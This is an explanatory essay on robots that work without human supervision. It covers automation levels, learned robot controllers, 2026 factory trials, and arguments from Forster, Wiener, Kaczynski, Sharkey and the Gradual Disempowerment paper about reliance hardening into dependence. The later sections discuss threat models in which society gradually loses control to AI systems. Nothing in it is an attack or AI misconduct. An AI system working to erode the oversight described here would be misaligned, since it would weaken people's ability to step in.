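# Reliance on unsupervised robots: how dependence forms and when to keep human oversight

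## What it means for a robot to work unsupervised

A robot works unsupervised when no person approves its actions beforehand or watches it closely enough to step in. Welding arms behind factory fences have worked this way for decades, as do robot vacuum cleaners in empty flats. Engineers are now extending the practice to jobs that used to need a person's judgement, such as driving a taxi through traffic or sorting flexible panels for a car. People rely on a robot when they let it do a task and act on the expectation that it will do it properly. Such reliance is ordinary and mostly useful. It becomes dependence when people can no longer end it without unacceptable losses, because the workers, skills or equipment that could do the job another way are gone. Much of the research on this problem comes from aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where people have used automatic systems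 the longest.

### Robots, automation and autonomy

Automation is broader than robotics and covers any machine or program that does work a person would otherwise do, from a thermostat to an autopilot. A robot is an automatic machine that moves itself or other objects through the physical world, under a program that people can change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the formal definition of an industrial robot, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that counts the world's robots, uses it in its statistics. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) gives the definition as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one direction in which the arm can slide or turn, and "reprogrammable" excludes machines that can only ever make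 one motion. ISO defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. A driverless taxi does not fit either definition well, but it raises the same questions about supervision because it senses its surroundings, chooses a course and moves without a driver.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without intervention, based on what it senses itself. An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, helps, takes over from or stops a robot. A robot can be autonomous without being unsupervised, or the reverse, because autonomy is a property of the machine and supervision depends on what people have arranged around it. A welding arm that repeats one motion all night in a locked cage has almost no autonomy and no supervisor. A driverless car on trial, with an engineer's hands hovering over the wheel, has a great deal of autonomy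 but is supervised at every moment.

An onlooker often cannot tell how much a robot is doing on its own and how much a person is controlling it. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) reports that Tesla had people remotely control its humanoid robot Optimus at its "We, Robot" event without telling the public beforehand, so the robot looked autonomous to the guests.

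### What a supervisor does

A supervisor is a person whose task is to approve, watch, help or stop a robot, on the spot or from a distance. In practice the word covers several jobs, which may fall to different people:

- Approving beforehand: the robot proposes an action and waits for a yes.
- Watching during the work, with a means of stopping the robot in reach.
- Helping when the robot is stuck, for instance by marking on a screen which of two overlapping boxes it should lift.
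- Taking over, either by steering the machine or by doing the work by hand.
- Checking afterwards, by inspecting the product or reading the robot's records.

These jobs protect against different things. Approval can prevent an error if the person understands the proposal. Watching helps only if the person can react before the harm is complete. Help on request works only if the robot's software detects the problem. A robot that puts the wrong part in the right slot, and has no sensor to register the mistake, won't send a request. A check afterwards can't prevent the first faulty part, but it may prevent later ones.

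Engineers and lawyers often describe supervision in terms made familiar by the debate on armed robots. A person is "in the loop" when the robot cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" when they watch a robot that acts by itself and can stop it. A robot works unsupervised when everyone is "out of the loop", meaning that nobody approves or watches its actions, though someone may still answer a call for help or inspect the result. These terms describe the assigned roles, which may differ from what happens in practice. A guard assigned to watch forty screens is officially on the loop for all of them, but can watch only one at a time and is out of the loop for the rest.

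### Levels and functions of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank gave the idea of degrees its best-known form in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. In outline:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
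4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts and tells the person only if its program determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its position mid-list suggests, because work stops at level 5 if the supervisor falls asleep, but continues at level 6, where silence counts as consent. From level 7 up, people find out about an action only after it has happened, if at all.

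A single number is too coarse to describe a whole robot, which may do one part of a task entirely by itself and leave another to people. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and proposed that designers choose a level of automation for each. A medical scanner can be highly automated in gathering and analysing information while a doctor makes every decision. The table applies these four functions, plus the check afterwards, to typical versions of three machines.

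| | Robot vacuum cleaner | Warehouse picking arm | Driverless taxi with remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Robot, with bump sensors and a camera or laser | Robot, with cameras over the bin | Robot, with cameras, radar and laser scanners |
| Analysing it | Robot maps the rooms | Robot tells one item from the next and rates possible grips | Robot identifies other road users and predicts their paths; remote staff interpret odd scenes |
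| Deciding | Owner sets times and forbidden areas; robot chooses the route | Order system names the item; robot chooses the grip, or a person does when every grip rates poorly | Passenger names the destination; robot chooses each manoeuvre; remote staff may suggest a way round an obstacle |
| Acting | Robot | Robot; a worker clears jams | Robot; staff on the scene move a car that cannot go on |
| Checking afterwards | Owner, by looking at the floor | Scales, barcode scanners and packers | Engineers, from recorded drives |

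All three machines work unsupervised by the definition above, because nobody approves their individual movements and, in normal operation, nobody watches them closely enough to step in. But they get very different amounts of human attention. Someone glances at the vacuum cleaner in the evening. The picking arm has a worker within walking distance and perhaps a remote worker who handles the hard grips for a whole row of arms. The taxi has the most human support. It has remote assistance, in which distant staff respond to a robot's requests or suggest what it should do, as Waymo's staff do for its driverless cars. The taxi's position on the ten-level scale also changes during a single trip. It is around level 7 or 8 for a lane change, and nearer the middle when a fallen tree blocks the street and the car requests advice. Saying that a robot "works unsupervised" therefore doesn't specify which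 of the supervisor's jobs remain, how many robots each person serves, or how fast help arrives.

### From repeating a motion to solving a problem

For most of the history of industrial robots, unsupervised work was possible because the robot had nothing to decide. An engineer guided the arm through a series of points or typed in their coordinates, and the arm repeated those movements for years. Feeders delivered each part in the same position, clamps held it there, and a fence kept people out. Such a robot can still fail, but an engineer can list most of the ways in advance, such as a missing or misplaced part, a worn gripper, or a dead sensor. The engineer can then add a switch for each one that stops the arm.

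Replaying a recorded path fails when objects shift or bend. The Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi, for example, has put humanoids to work on the panels that line a car's centre console. As Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* explains, these panels are fairly large and irregular, lie differently in each container, and are flexible enough to bend in the grip. The robot must recognise a panel, choose where to hold it, coordinate both arms and slide it into a rack in the order in which cars arrive on the line. It uses force sensors, and CHIP (2026) describes how it can shift position and try again when a panel jams, where a simpler machine would halt the process. According to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), Xiaomi combined vision with touch and used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward.

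A robot that solves problems stops less often and can do jobs that no fixed program could. But an engineer has seen and approved the exact motion a programmed arm will make, whereas for a robot that solves problems, the engineer has approved only a method for producing motions. The robot's next motion may be one that nobody has seen.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Xiaomi's first factory trial used a vision-language-action model with 4.7 billion parameters, according to CHIP. Helix, from the Californian company Figure AI, is easier to follow because it divides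 the job between a slow part and a fast one. The figures below are the company's, as reported by Tech Times (2026).

The slow part, System 2, is a vision-language model that its makers first trained on material from the internet. Seven to nine times a second, it uses the scene and the instruction to determine what needs doing, for example turning over the parcel on the left because its barcode faces up. It passes the result to the fast part, System 1, as a string of numbers that a person cannot read as a plan. System 1 combines those numbers with the camera images and the position of the robot's body to produce precise commands for 35 joints. It does this 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each System 2 update. The robot's movements change the view, and the cycle repeats. Everything runs on computers inside the robot, without a link to a data centre.

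The network learned how to grasp a parcel from human demonstrations rather than from rules written by engineers. Operators steered robots through tasks by remote control for about 500 hours, and training adjusted the network's weights until its commands resembled theirs. In January 2026, Figure extended the system to the legs with Helix-02. A third layer, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, replaced over 109,000 lines of hand-written code for walking and balance.

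Those discarded lines help explain why such a robot's errors are harder to foresee. An engineer can read code to work out what happens when a sensor returns zero, but can't read a network's weights in the same way. Engineers have to learn the network's behaviour by testing it, and tests cover only a sample of the situations the robot will meet. The network works best in situations that resemble its training data, but resemblance is hard to judge from outside, since a change that a person would hardly notice, such as a shinier floor, may matter a good deal to software that works from camera images. Small errors can also compound. If a hand closes a centimetre off, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contained, and the network computes its next command from that view. The result may not look like a malfunction. A programmed arm that has lost its part usually closes on air and stops,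 whereas a learned controller may carry on smoothly with the wrong object.

Factory robots have had difficulty with changing conditions and unfamiliar materials. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that success rates above 95% were feasible in the laboratory, but on the factory floor, oil stains, moving people and shifting light meant engineers had to keep refining the training data to maintain 98%. The robots' hands could not grip the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, general manager of the sewing-robot company Aitu, calls adaptation to unfamiliar materials and objects a key unsolved problem. The company says its robots separate pieces of fabric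 correctly 97% of the time, for one type of fabric and one category of product.

Speed also limits what a supervisor can do. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and in that time Helix sends about fifty sets of joint commands, too many for anyone to approve. A supervisor can approve the task and can stop the robot after a movement has begun to go wrong, so oversight depends more on the choice of which tasks to permit than it did with a programmed arm.

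### How far unsupervised work had spread by late 2026

Nobody counts unsupervised robots separately, so the closest available figure is the total number of robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a stock of 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and IFR forecasts annual installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most of these robots' work is probably the older kind of unsupervised work, repeating a motion in a prepared space, but the statistics do not separate it from the newer kind.

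Outside the factory, IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 that carry goods, and about 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines. It also reports sales of 8,400 surgical robots. Surgeons usually control these directly, so a robot sale does not necessarily mean unsupervised work. These totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) lists greater autonomy through AI first among the federation's five trends.

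Humanoids get most of the attention but make up a very small part of these numbers. IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025, and noted that most applications are still specialised and often need a remote human operator. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports that many of the machines do no productive work yet: research institutes and companies bought them to collect training data, and carmakers' pilots usually involve a few robots at a time, sometimes dozens. City News Service gives a far higher figure for China alone, with about 18,000 shipped in 2025 and 62,500 expected in 2026. The two counts almost certainly cover different sets of machines, and IFR's excludes smaller humanoids as well as consumer and military models.

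Companies spent 2026 trying to show that humanoids could last a working shift. On 13 May Figure broadcast a team of its robots sorting small packages for eight hours. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, called the run fully autonomous and put the pace at human level, about three seconds a package, but CHIP pointed out that the company gave no formal success rate. The Leju robots at ZhaoFeng have a longer record, with more than 60,000 parts handled in a year at a reported success rate above 98%. However, they need 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15, and they ran for only around 1,000 hours that year. One machine working an eight-hour shift 250 days a year would run for 2,000 hours, so the robots worked about half time if the figure is for each robot, and far less if it is the total for all dozen. Lou told Xinhua that humanoids perform individual processes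 well but cannot yet run an entire production flow without people. A simple calculation supports his view, since twenty steps in a row, each with a 98% chance of success and no means of recovery, would all succeed only about two times in three.

### Xiaomi's trial in numbers

Xiaomi's trials provide the clearest public series of figures for one company's humanoids, though all the figures come from Xiaomi and no independent body has measured the robots. In March 2026, humanoids in its car factory picked self-tapping nuts from a feeder and placed them in a fixture for tightening. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported a 90.2% success rate over three hours of continuous autonomous operation, within the line's 76-second cycle time. By July the rate at that station had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid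 robots in auto factory* (2026). The success rate was 90% for two new tasks, sorting console panels and folding empty parts bins.

How much supervision a robot needs at a 98% success rate depends on how often it repeats the task. At 76 seconds a cycle, it performs about 379 operations in an eight-hour shift, so a 2% failure rate means between 7 and 8 failures, or roughly one an hour. CHIP made the same calculation and compared the result with the human success rate of 99%, which would give fewer than four failures a shift. The March rate would have produced about 37. If failures are independent, the chance of a whole shift without one is about 1 in 2,000 at 98%, and the success rate would have to reach 99.8% for a shift without failures to be as likely as not.

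A robot with a 98% success rate can work without anyone watching, provided that its failures are noticeable and someone is free to come about once an hour. One worker looking after ten such robots would be called about every six minutes, which is a full job, though a different one from loading nuts. These estimates assume that the 76-second cycle time from March still applied in July. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that in July Xiaomi gave no cycle time, running time, level of autonomy or number of parts. The company also hasn't explained whether a fumble that the robot corrected by itself counts as a success. If it does, all of the 7 or 8 failures may need a person; otherwise, the robot may be able to correct some of them itself.

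In November, Xiaomi reported that its robots had worked a full shift. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) relays the company's claim that its robot met a full day's production needs at the panel-sorting station while correcting errors by itself. The company's video, which Innovation Post examined, compresses the run into six minutes. The counter reaches 8 hours and 5 minutes of work by two humanoids, but the elapsed time was longer because the run included two recharging stops of undisclosed length. At one point a humanoid drops a panel, and a third robot, a humanlike torso on wheels, picks it up. One would expect a worker to do this, and if robots do it routinely, there is one less reason to keep a person near the line. Xiaomi published no new success rate for the panels and did not disclose whether human operators stepped in during the run, so outsiders cannot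 tell how much human supervision was removed.

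## The argument that reliance turns into dependence

A factory that lets one robot pick up what another has dropped, as Xiaomi did in its full-shift run, relies on robots slightly more than before but doesn't yet depend on them. It can soon go back to having people do the job, as long as it employs people who know how and the racks suit human hands. Critics of automation have argued for more than a century that people tend to lose this ability without deciding to give it up.

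### Use, reliance, overreliance and dependence

Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A nurse who walks beside it and checks every box on arrival uses the robot but doesn't rely on it. She relies on it once she sends it off alone and plans her round around the box being there. If the robot gets stuck on one trip in fifty and she sends it with a drug that a patient needs within minutes, she overrelies on it, because its record doesn't justify expecting the drug to arrive in time. The hospital depends on the robot once it has dismissed the porters and turned their trolley store into an office, because a week without the robot would then leave patients without medicine.

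People overrely on a robot when they misjudge how far they can trust it, and they depend on it when they have no adequate alternative. Either can happen without the other. A driver who reads messages while an assistance system steers the car is overrelying on it, but she can still drive. A patient with a pacemaker may judge its reliability correctly and still depend on it completely. Better information about robots can therefore correct overreliance, but it does not reduce dependence. A hospital with no porters to take over a robot's work depends on the robot even if the manager knows its failure rate precisely.

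### What it would cost to stop

One way to detect dependence is to ask what problems it would cause to stop the machines for a day, a month and a year. In IEEE's interview *On the Use of AI*, the engineer Jeff Robbins quotes the writer Stewart Brand's remark that people notice the freedoms a new technology brings before they notice the dependencies, which may take a crisis to discover. Asking about a stoppage is a way to look for those dependencies without waiting for a crisis. The table applies this test to two familiar kinds of automation that are not robots, to a robotic warehouse, and to an imagined care home where robots do all the lifting, washing and feeding. The entries are rough judgements.

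| | A day | A month | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts without attendants | Most people climb the stairs; wheelchair users and hospital patients cannot | The upper floors of tall buildings empty | Owners could fit hand controls and hire attendants |
| Satellite navigation | Drivers lose time; phone networks that take their clock signal from the satellites switch to backup clocks | Backup clocks drift; delivery drivers relearn routes; ships and aircraft use older aids | Governments could extend radio beacons on the ground |
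| Robotic warehouse | Parcels arrive late | Customers order elsewhere | The company rebuilds the hall for human pickers, or closes |
| Care home staffed by robots | Residents miss meals, medicines and help to turn in bed, and some come to serious harm | Agency staff and relatives cover part of the work; other homes take some residents | The home recruits and trains a new staff |

People depend on a machine when the replacement time is longer than the tolerance time. The replacement time is how long it takes to set up another way of doing the work, and the tolerance time is how long people can go without the service before the harm becomes unacceptable. In the care home, the tolerance time is a few hours and the replacement time is weeks at best. The warehouse company might survive a few weeks without its robots, but setting up another way to do the work could take most of a year in the densest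 warehouses, where the robots travel on top of a grid of stacked bins with no room for a person to walk. The company therefore depends on the robots. Its customers do not, because they can wait indefinitely as long as other shops deliver.

The consequences of a failure also depend on exactly what stops working. A fifty-storey tower is useless without lifts, but that was already true when attendants operated them. Automation removed the attendants, and the main costs of bringing them back would be wages and a refit. Satellite navigation is a mixed case. Robbins points out that a driver who follows directions turn by turn may have no idea where he is if the system breaks down, though he can stop and ask. A phone network that sets its clocks by satellite can't recover that way once they drift.

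As reliance grows, the replacement time lengthens, for example when a company closes a training course or sells its old equipment. The tolerance time shortens as customers and other firms plan around the service and keep less stock of their own. Reliance becomes dependence when the replacement time exceeds the tolerance time. This change isn't visible when it happens, because the robots keep running as before.

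### The argument step by step

The argument that reliance on robots tends to end in dependence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People hand robots more of the problem-solving, because on average robots do it better or more cheaply.
2. As failures become rare, supervisors seem to have nothing to do, and managers reduce their number.
3. Attention, skills and equipment that nobody uses decay.
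4. Robots still fail sometimes.
5. So when a serious failure comes, nobody can step in before the harm is done.

The claim about performance concerns the average. A robot can beat people on ordinary parcels and still do much worse on the unusual ones, which the supervisor was there to handle. The claim about idle supervisors is largely arithmetic. Xiaomi's nut-loading robot fails about once an hour, which still gives a nearby worker something to do. At the same pace but with a 99.99% success rate, it would fail about once in 26 shifts, so the worker would wait more than five weeks between failures. If a failure could injure someone, keeping the worker there may still be worth the wage, but the company's accounts will show only the wage and not the injury that was avoided.

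The claim about decay comes from research showing that people who monitor automatic systems pay less attention when the machine seldom fails, and from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators lose the skills they need to take over. Few people dispute that robots still fail, but a failure that stops one robot is very different from a shared failure that stops them all.

The four premises support the conclusion only if the failure also does its harm faster than the remaining people can recover. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that stalls under a sofa satisfies all four premises but harms nobody. The argument also fails if a company holds regular drills, if the law sets a minimum staffing level, or if the robot can always stop safely and wait.

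The argument holds even if robots become more reliable. The expected harm in a year is the number of failures multiplied by the harm each one does, so the total can rise even as failures become rarer, if each one does more harm. Suppose a warehouse has 100 stoppages a year and its staff clear each one in an hour, for a loss of 100 hours. Better robots reduce the stoppages to two a year, but nobody on site can now clear them, so each lasts three days and the warehouse loses 144 hours. If each lasted two days instead, it would lose 96 hours, slightly fewer than before. Defenders and critics of unsupervised work can therefore agree that robots are becoming more reliable and still disagree about the total harm.

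### How dependence creeps up

Critics call this kind of dependence "creeping" because it arises from many small decisions. A hypothetical warehouse that supplies medicines to hospitals has 60 picking robots, aisles wide enough for people, staff who can pick by hand, and a contract with a second warehouse to take over its orders in an emergency. Each time a robot requests help, an attendant spends three minutes fixing the problem.

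| Year | How often each robot needs help | The manager's decision | The reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice an hour | Ten attendants on each shift | The requests fill the time of six people, and some coincide |
| 2 | Once in two hours | Three attendants | The requests fill the time of one and a half people |
| 3 | Once in an eight-hour shift | One attendant | All 60 robots together need about 22 minutes of help an hour |
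| 4 | Once in five shifts | No attendant on site; one remote worker serves twelve such warehouses | The last attendant was idle for more than 90% of the shift |
| 5 | The same | No more practice days for picking by hand | Each one costs a day's output, and nobody has needed the skill |
| 6 | The same | Racks in the aisles | They add a quarter to the storage space |
| 7 | The same | No more contract with the second warehouse | The company has paid for it for six years without using it |

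In the eighth year, a faulty software update stops the robots in all twelve warehouses. At three minutes per robot, restarting all 720 would take the one remote worker 36 hours, if she can restart them remotely at all. The staff on site have never picked orders by hand and have no aisles to walk along, and the second warehouse has other customers.

If the manager had proposed in the first year to remove the attendants, the hand-picking, the aisles and the second warehouse all at once, the directors would have asked how the hospitals would get their medicines when the robots stopped. They never asked, because each proposal removed only one thing from the previous year's arrangement, and nobody compared the last arrangement with the first. A seller of garden furniture might reasonably have approved the entire plan, since seven years of savings could outweigh a week of late deliveries, but it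 too would have missed that comparison if it had approved the changes one at a time.

A manager can remove a protection without seeing any effect for years, because the remaining protections cover for it. Suppose the warehouse has ten serious stoppages a year, and that the attendants, the hand-pickers and the second warehouse would each contain nine out of ten of them, independently of the others. With all three protections, one stoppage in a thousand is uncontained, which is one every hundred years on average. With two protections, the average is one every ten years; with one, it is one a year; and with none, it is ten a year. After the manager removes the first protection, there is still a 90% chance that the next year will pass without an uncontained stoppage, so a manager who takes a quiet year as proof that the protection was unnecessary will usually be misled.

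### From Forster to Wiener

Most of these steps appear in Forster's (1909) short story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live alone in small underground rooms and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. The apparatus that repairs the Machine begins to fail. People complain about noises in the music and a stink in the bathwater, and then get used to them. Each engineer knows only his own part of the Machine, so when it stops, nobody can restart it and the inhabitants die. The story was early to link gradual decay with people's willingness to adjust to it, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

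The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added that a machine's speed can prevent people from controlling it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people may understand a machine in principle but not work out what it is doing until it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel what position he is in. An off switch is similarly useless to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

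Wiener's evidence included draughts programs that improved with practice and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He also compared machines to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both intelligent and obedient, though complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. The owner of a problem-solving robot faces a milder form of the same difficulty.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In an extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and held that some problems should, in fairness, be given to machines. Two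 decades later, in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

Samuel's reply answers the fear that machines will rebel, but not the bottle factory example, in which the machine does exactly what its owner asked for and ruins him because he notices too late. The two men were closer in their views of human failings than Samuel's tone suggests. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener described the danger of machines getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness". If he is right, dependence results from what people neglect to do, and they can prevent it.

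### Kaczynski's passage and its critics

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. He threatened to kill again unless newspapers printed his manifesto. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across a passage from it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski only on the next page. Joy (2000) reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his, and he called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane. But he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and thought he had to confront it.

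The passage describes a society that gradually becomes dependent on machines, without choosing to hand them power or losing it to a revolt. People let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running become too complex for people to make, and people can no longer switch the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". In the terms used above, the tolerance time has shrunk almost to nothing, and the replacement time has become longer than a lifetime. Kaczynski also described an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and the majority, whose work nobody needs, live at the elite's mercy.

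Joy made a similar point about new technologies in general, writing that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and great danger. When he asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but Forster's characters also came to accept the failing Machine by getting used to each change.

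The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, objects that Kaczynski counts only technology's harms. Kaczynski leaves out vaccines, sewers, fertilisers and the more than doubling of average life expectancy since the late eighteenth century. He worries that modern lives depend on power plants that might fail, but not that earlier lives depended on rain that might not fall. He also claims, without argument, that industrial society can end only in extinction or a life like that of domestic animals, though he maintains elsewhere that no society can predict its own future. Moen concludes that the case for destroying industry, by terrorism if necessary, fails once one counts benefits and harms by the same standard.

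Moen accepts two of the worries, that people can't foresee the effects of a new technology well enough to control them, and that groups that hold back lose ground to groups that don't. He also retells Kaczynski's example of the car, which was at first an optional convenience. Cities then grew in ways that made walking difficult, and people who would rather have walked had to buy cars. They lost that alternative because of other people's choices, not because cars failed. As remedies, Moen favors research into the largest risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation on regulating new technologies.

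### Robots that care for people

In the cases so far, except that of the car, the harm comes when a machine fails or does too much of what its owner asked for. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey described a harm that can occur while a robot works perfectly. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008), he discussed child-minding robots from Japanese and South Korean companies, which could talk, play games, recognise faces and alert a parent when a child moved out of range. He did not object to short sessions, which he compared to television. He worried that because a robot keeps a child physically safe, parents could leave the child without human company for many hours a day, or perhaps for days.

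Nobody knows what that would do to an infant, and testing it would be unethical. The closest evidence Sharkey cites is that infant monkeys who could form attachments only to inanimate substitutes developed severe social problems. This is weak evidence about a child who also has parents, but it is a reason not to assume that physical safety is enough.

Sharkey saw a similar risk for old people. Machines that feed or bathe them, or remind them to take medicine, can help them stay in their own homes. But the person who did those jobs was often also their main human company, so when a robot takes over the bathing, they lose the visit too. Sharkey called for public discussion to set limits before "the industry and busy parents" set them by default. He wanted people to decide about robot care as a whole while the steps towards it were still small.

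Sharkey's remarks on armed robots add another reason why supervisors disappear. The American forces wanted one soldier to direct many robots, but one soldier cannot control several at once, so the plan required robots that could act by themselves. The planners left supervision out from the start, rather than dropping it after a long run of success had made it seem unnecessary.

### A society that can no longer choose

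The fullest recent statement of the argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), covers AI in general, including robots. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines do the work, that need weakens, and people lose influence even if no machine rebels. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

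They name several mechanisms that would push firms in this direction. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Another mechanism is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, where people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, because they expect a machine to take it over. This adds to the premise about decay, because a skill can begin to disappear before any robot can do the job. A young person who expects driverless lorries within ten years may not train as a lorry driver, and the resulting shortage of drivers becomes a reason to buy driverless lorries.

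Kulveit and his co-authors are arguing for a much larger conclusion than Wiener's bottle factory supports. In the modest version of the argument, the operator of a particular robot system can't cope when the robots fail. In the strong version, a society can no longer choose to do without its machines or to run them differently, even if they never break down. Evidence for the modest version, such as a warehouse that stands still for three days, doesn't establish the strong one, which needs further premises:

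- Machines do the work in most essential sectors at once, so that no sector still run by people can lend its staff to the others.
- Firms and states that keep people in charge lose to those that do not.
- Laws, unions and treaties fail to stop this.
- Rebuilding human capacity would take longer than the society could bear to wait.
- What the machines do, or what their owners want from them, departs from what most people want.

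The premise about competition has the most support, and even Moen grants it. The premise about laws is weaker. Regulators still require two pilots in an airliner, although an autopilot flies most of the route and airlines would save money with only one pilot. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence in one area can erode influence in another: companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby governments, and a government that supports its citizens out of taxes on AI profits gains power over them. These pressures are real, but it is unclear how often they would overcome a determined regulator.

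Physical robots are further from meeting the premise about breadth than any other premise. In 2026 a sewing-robot maker said that humanoids still could not run an entire production flow without people. Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, even after the arrival of the tractor and the assembly line. They argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it may compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking, leaving few tasks for displaced workers to move into. For manual work, this would also require robots as versatile as human bodies, at a price employers would pay.

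The strong version also assumes that technological progress continues uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, identifies this as an assumption they share. If progress stalled for a decade with half of a country's warehouses automated, the other half would still have human pickers who could teach the job.

Repeated modest failures might add up to the strong version. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions weaken a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. But small failures can also build resilience. A company that has lost three days of orders may bring back its hand-pickers, and a country that has had one bad blackout may build reserves. The outcome depends on whether people repair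 the cause or, like Forster's characters, get used to the symptoms.

### The objection from ordinary dependence

Defenders of automation can answer that all civilisation rests on dependence. City dwellers can't grow their own food, and few people could make a pencil. Wiener observed in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that wheat farmers had long depended on the McCormick reaper, a harvesting machine. Hardly anyone regards that as a disaster. People who depended only on their own hands were poorer and died younger. On this view, dependence on robots is just another case of the division of labour.

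The objection is right that dependence is not bad in itself. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson similarly argues that the people in Forster's story die because they have adapted to a "narrow and unreliable niche", not because they adapted at all. But the examples differ a good deal. Dependence is harmless when failures are mild and occur independently of one another, people can rebuild the alternative in time, and the supplier's interests don't conflict with the user's.

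The reaper came close to meeting all three. When one broke, a neighbor usually had one that worked, and for many years farms still had scythes and people who could use them. The maker wanted reapers to work so that it could sell more of them. If it had been the only firm able to repair them, its interests might have diverged from the farmers', because it could have charged more for repairs at harvest time. Robbins similarly tells IEEE that the companies that create AI gain the most from dependence on it. A robot that stops working when its owner cancels a software subscription gives its maker this kind of power year-round.

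Electricity fails the test, since a blackout can be severe, affects everyone at once, and leaves no time to build another grid. People accept the dependence because the benefits are enormous, but they also pay for protection against it, with reserve power stations, generators in hospitals and regulators who limit prices. Dependence on rain was worse, because a drought struck every farm in a region at once and people starved. People have always lived with such dependence, either because they had no better choice or because the benefits were worth the risk, so its long history doesn't show that it was harmless. A pacemaker is also worth the risk, though its failure may be fatal and the patient can't replace it at home.

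Dependence that misses one of the conditions may therefore still be worthwhile, but its defenders have to show what it gains and who pays for the protection. An office with several robot vacuum cleaners meets all three conditions, because a broken one leaves only a dusty floor, which someone can sweep with a broom. The care home staffed entirely by robots may miss all three. A failure can injure residents within hours, a software fault could stop every robot in the building, and finding trained carers takes weeks or months. The owner saves wages on every human visit that a robot replaces, while a resident who misses the company may be too frail to complain or move elsewhere.

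## Why people stop watching a reliable robot

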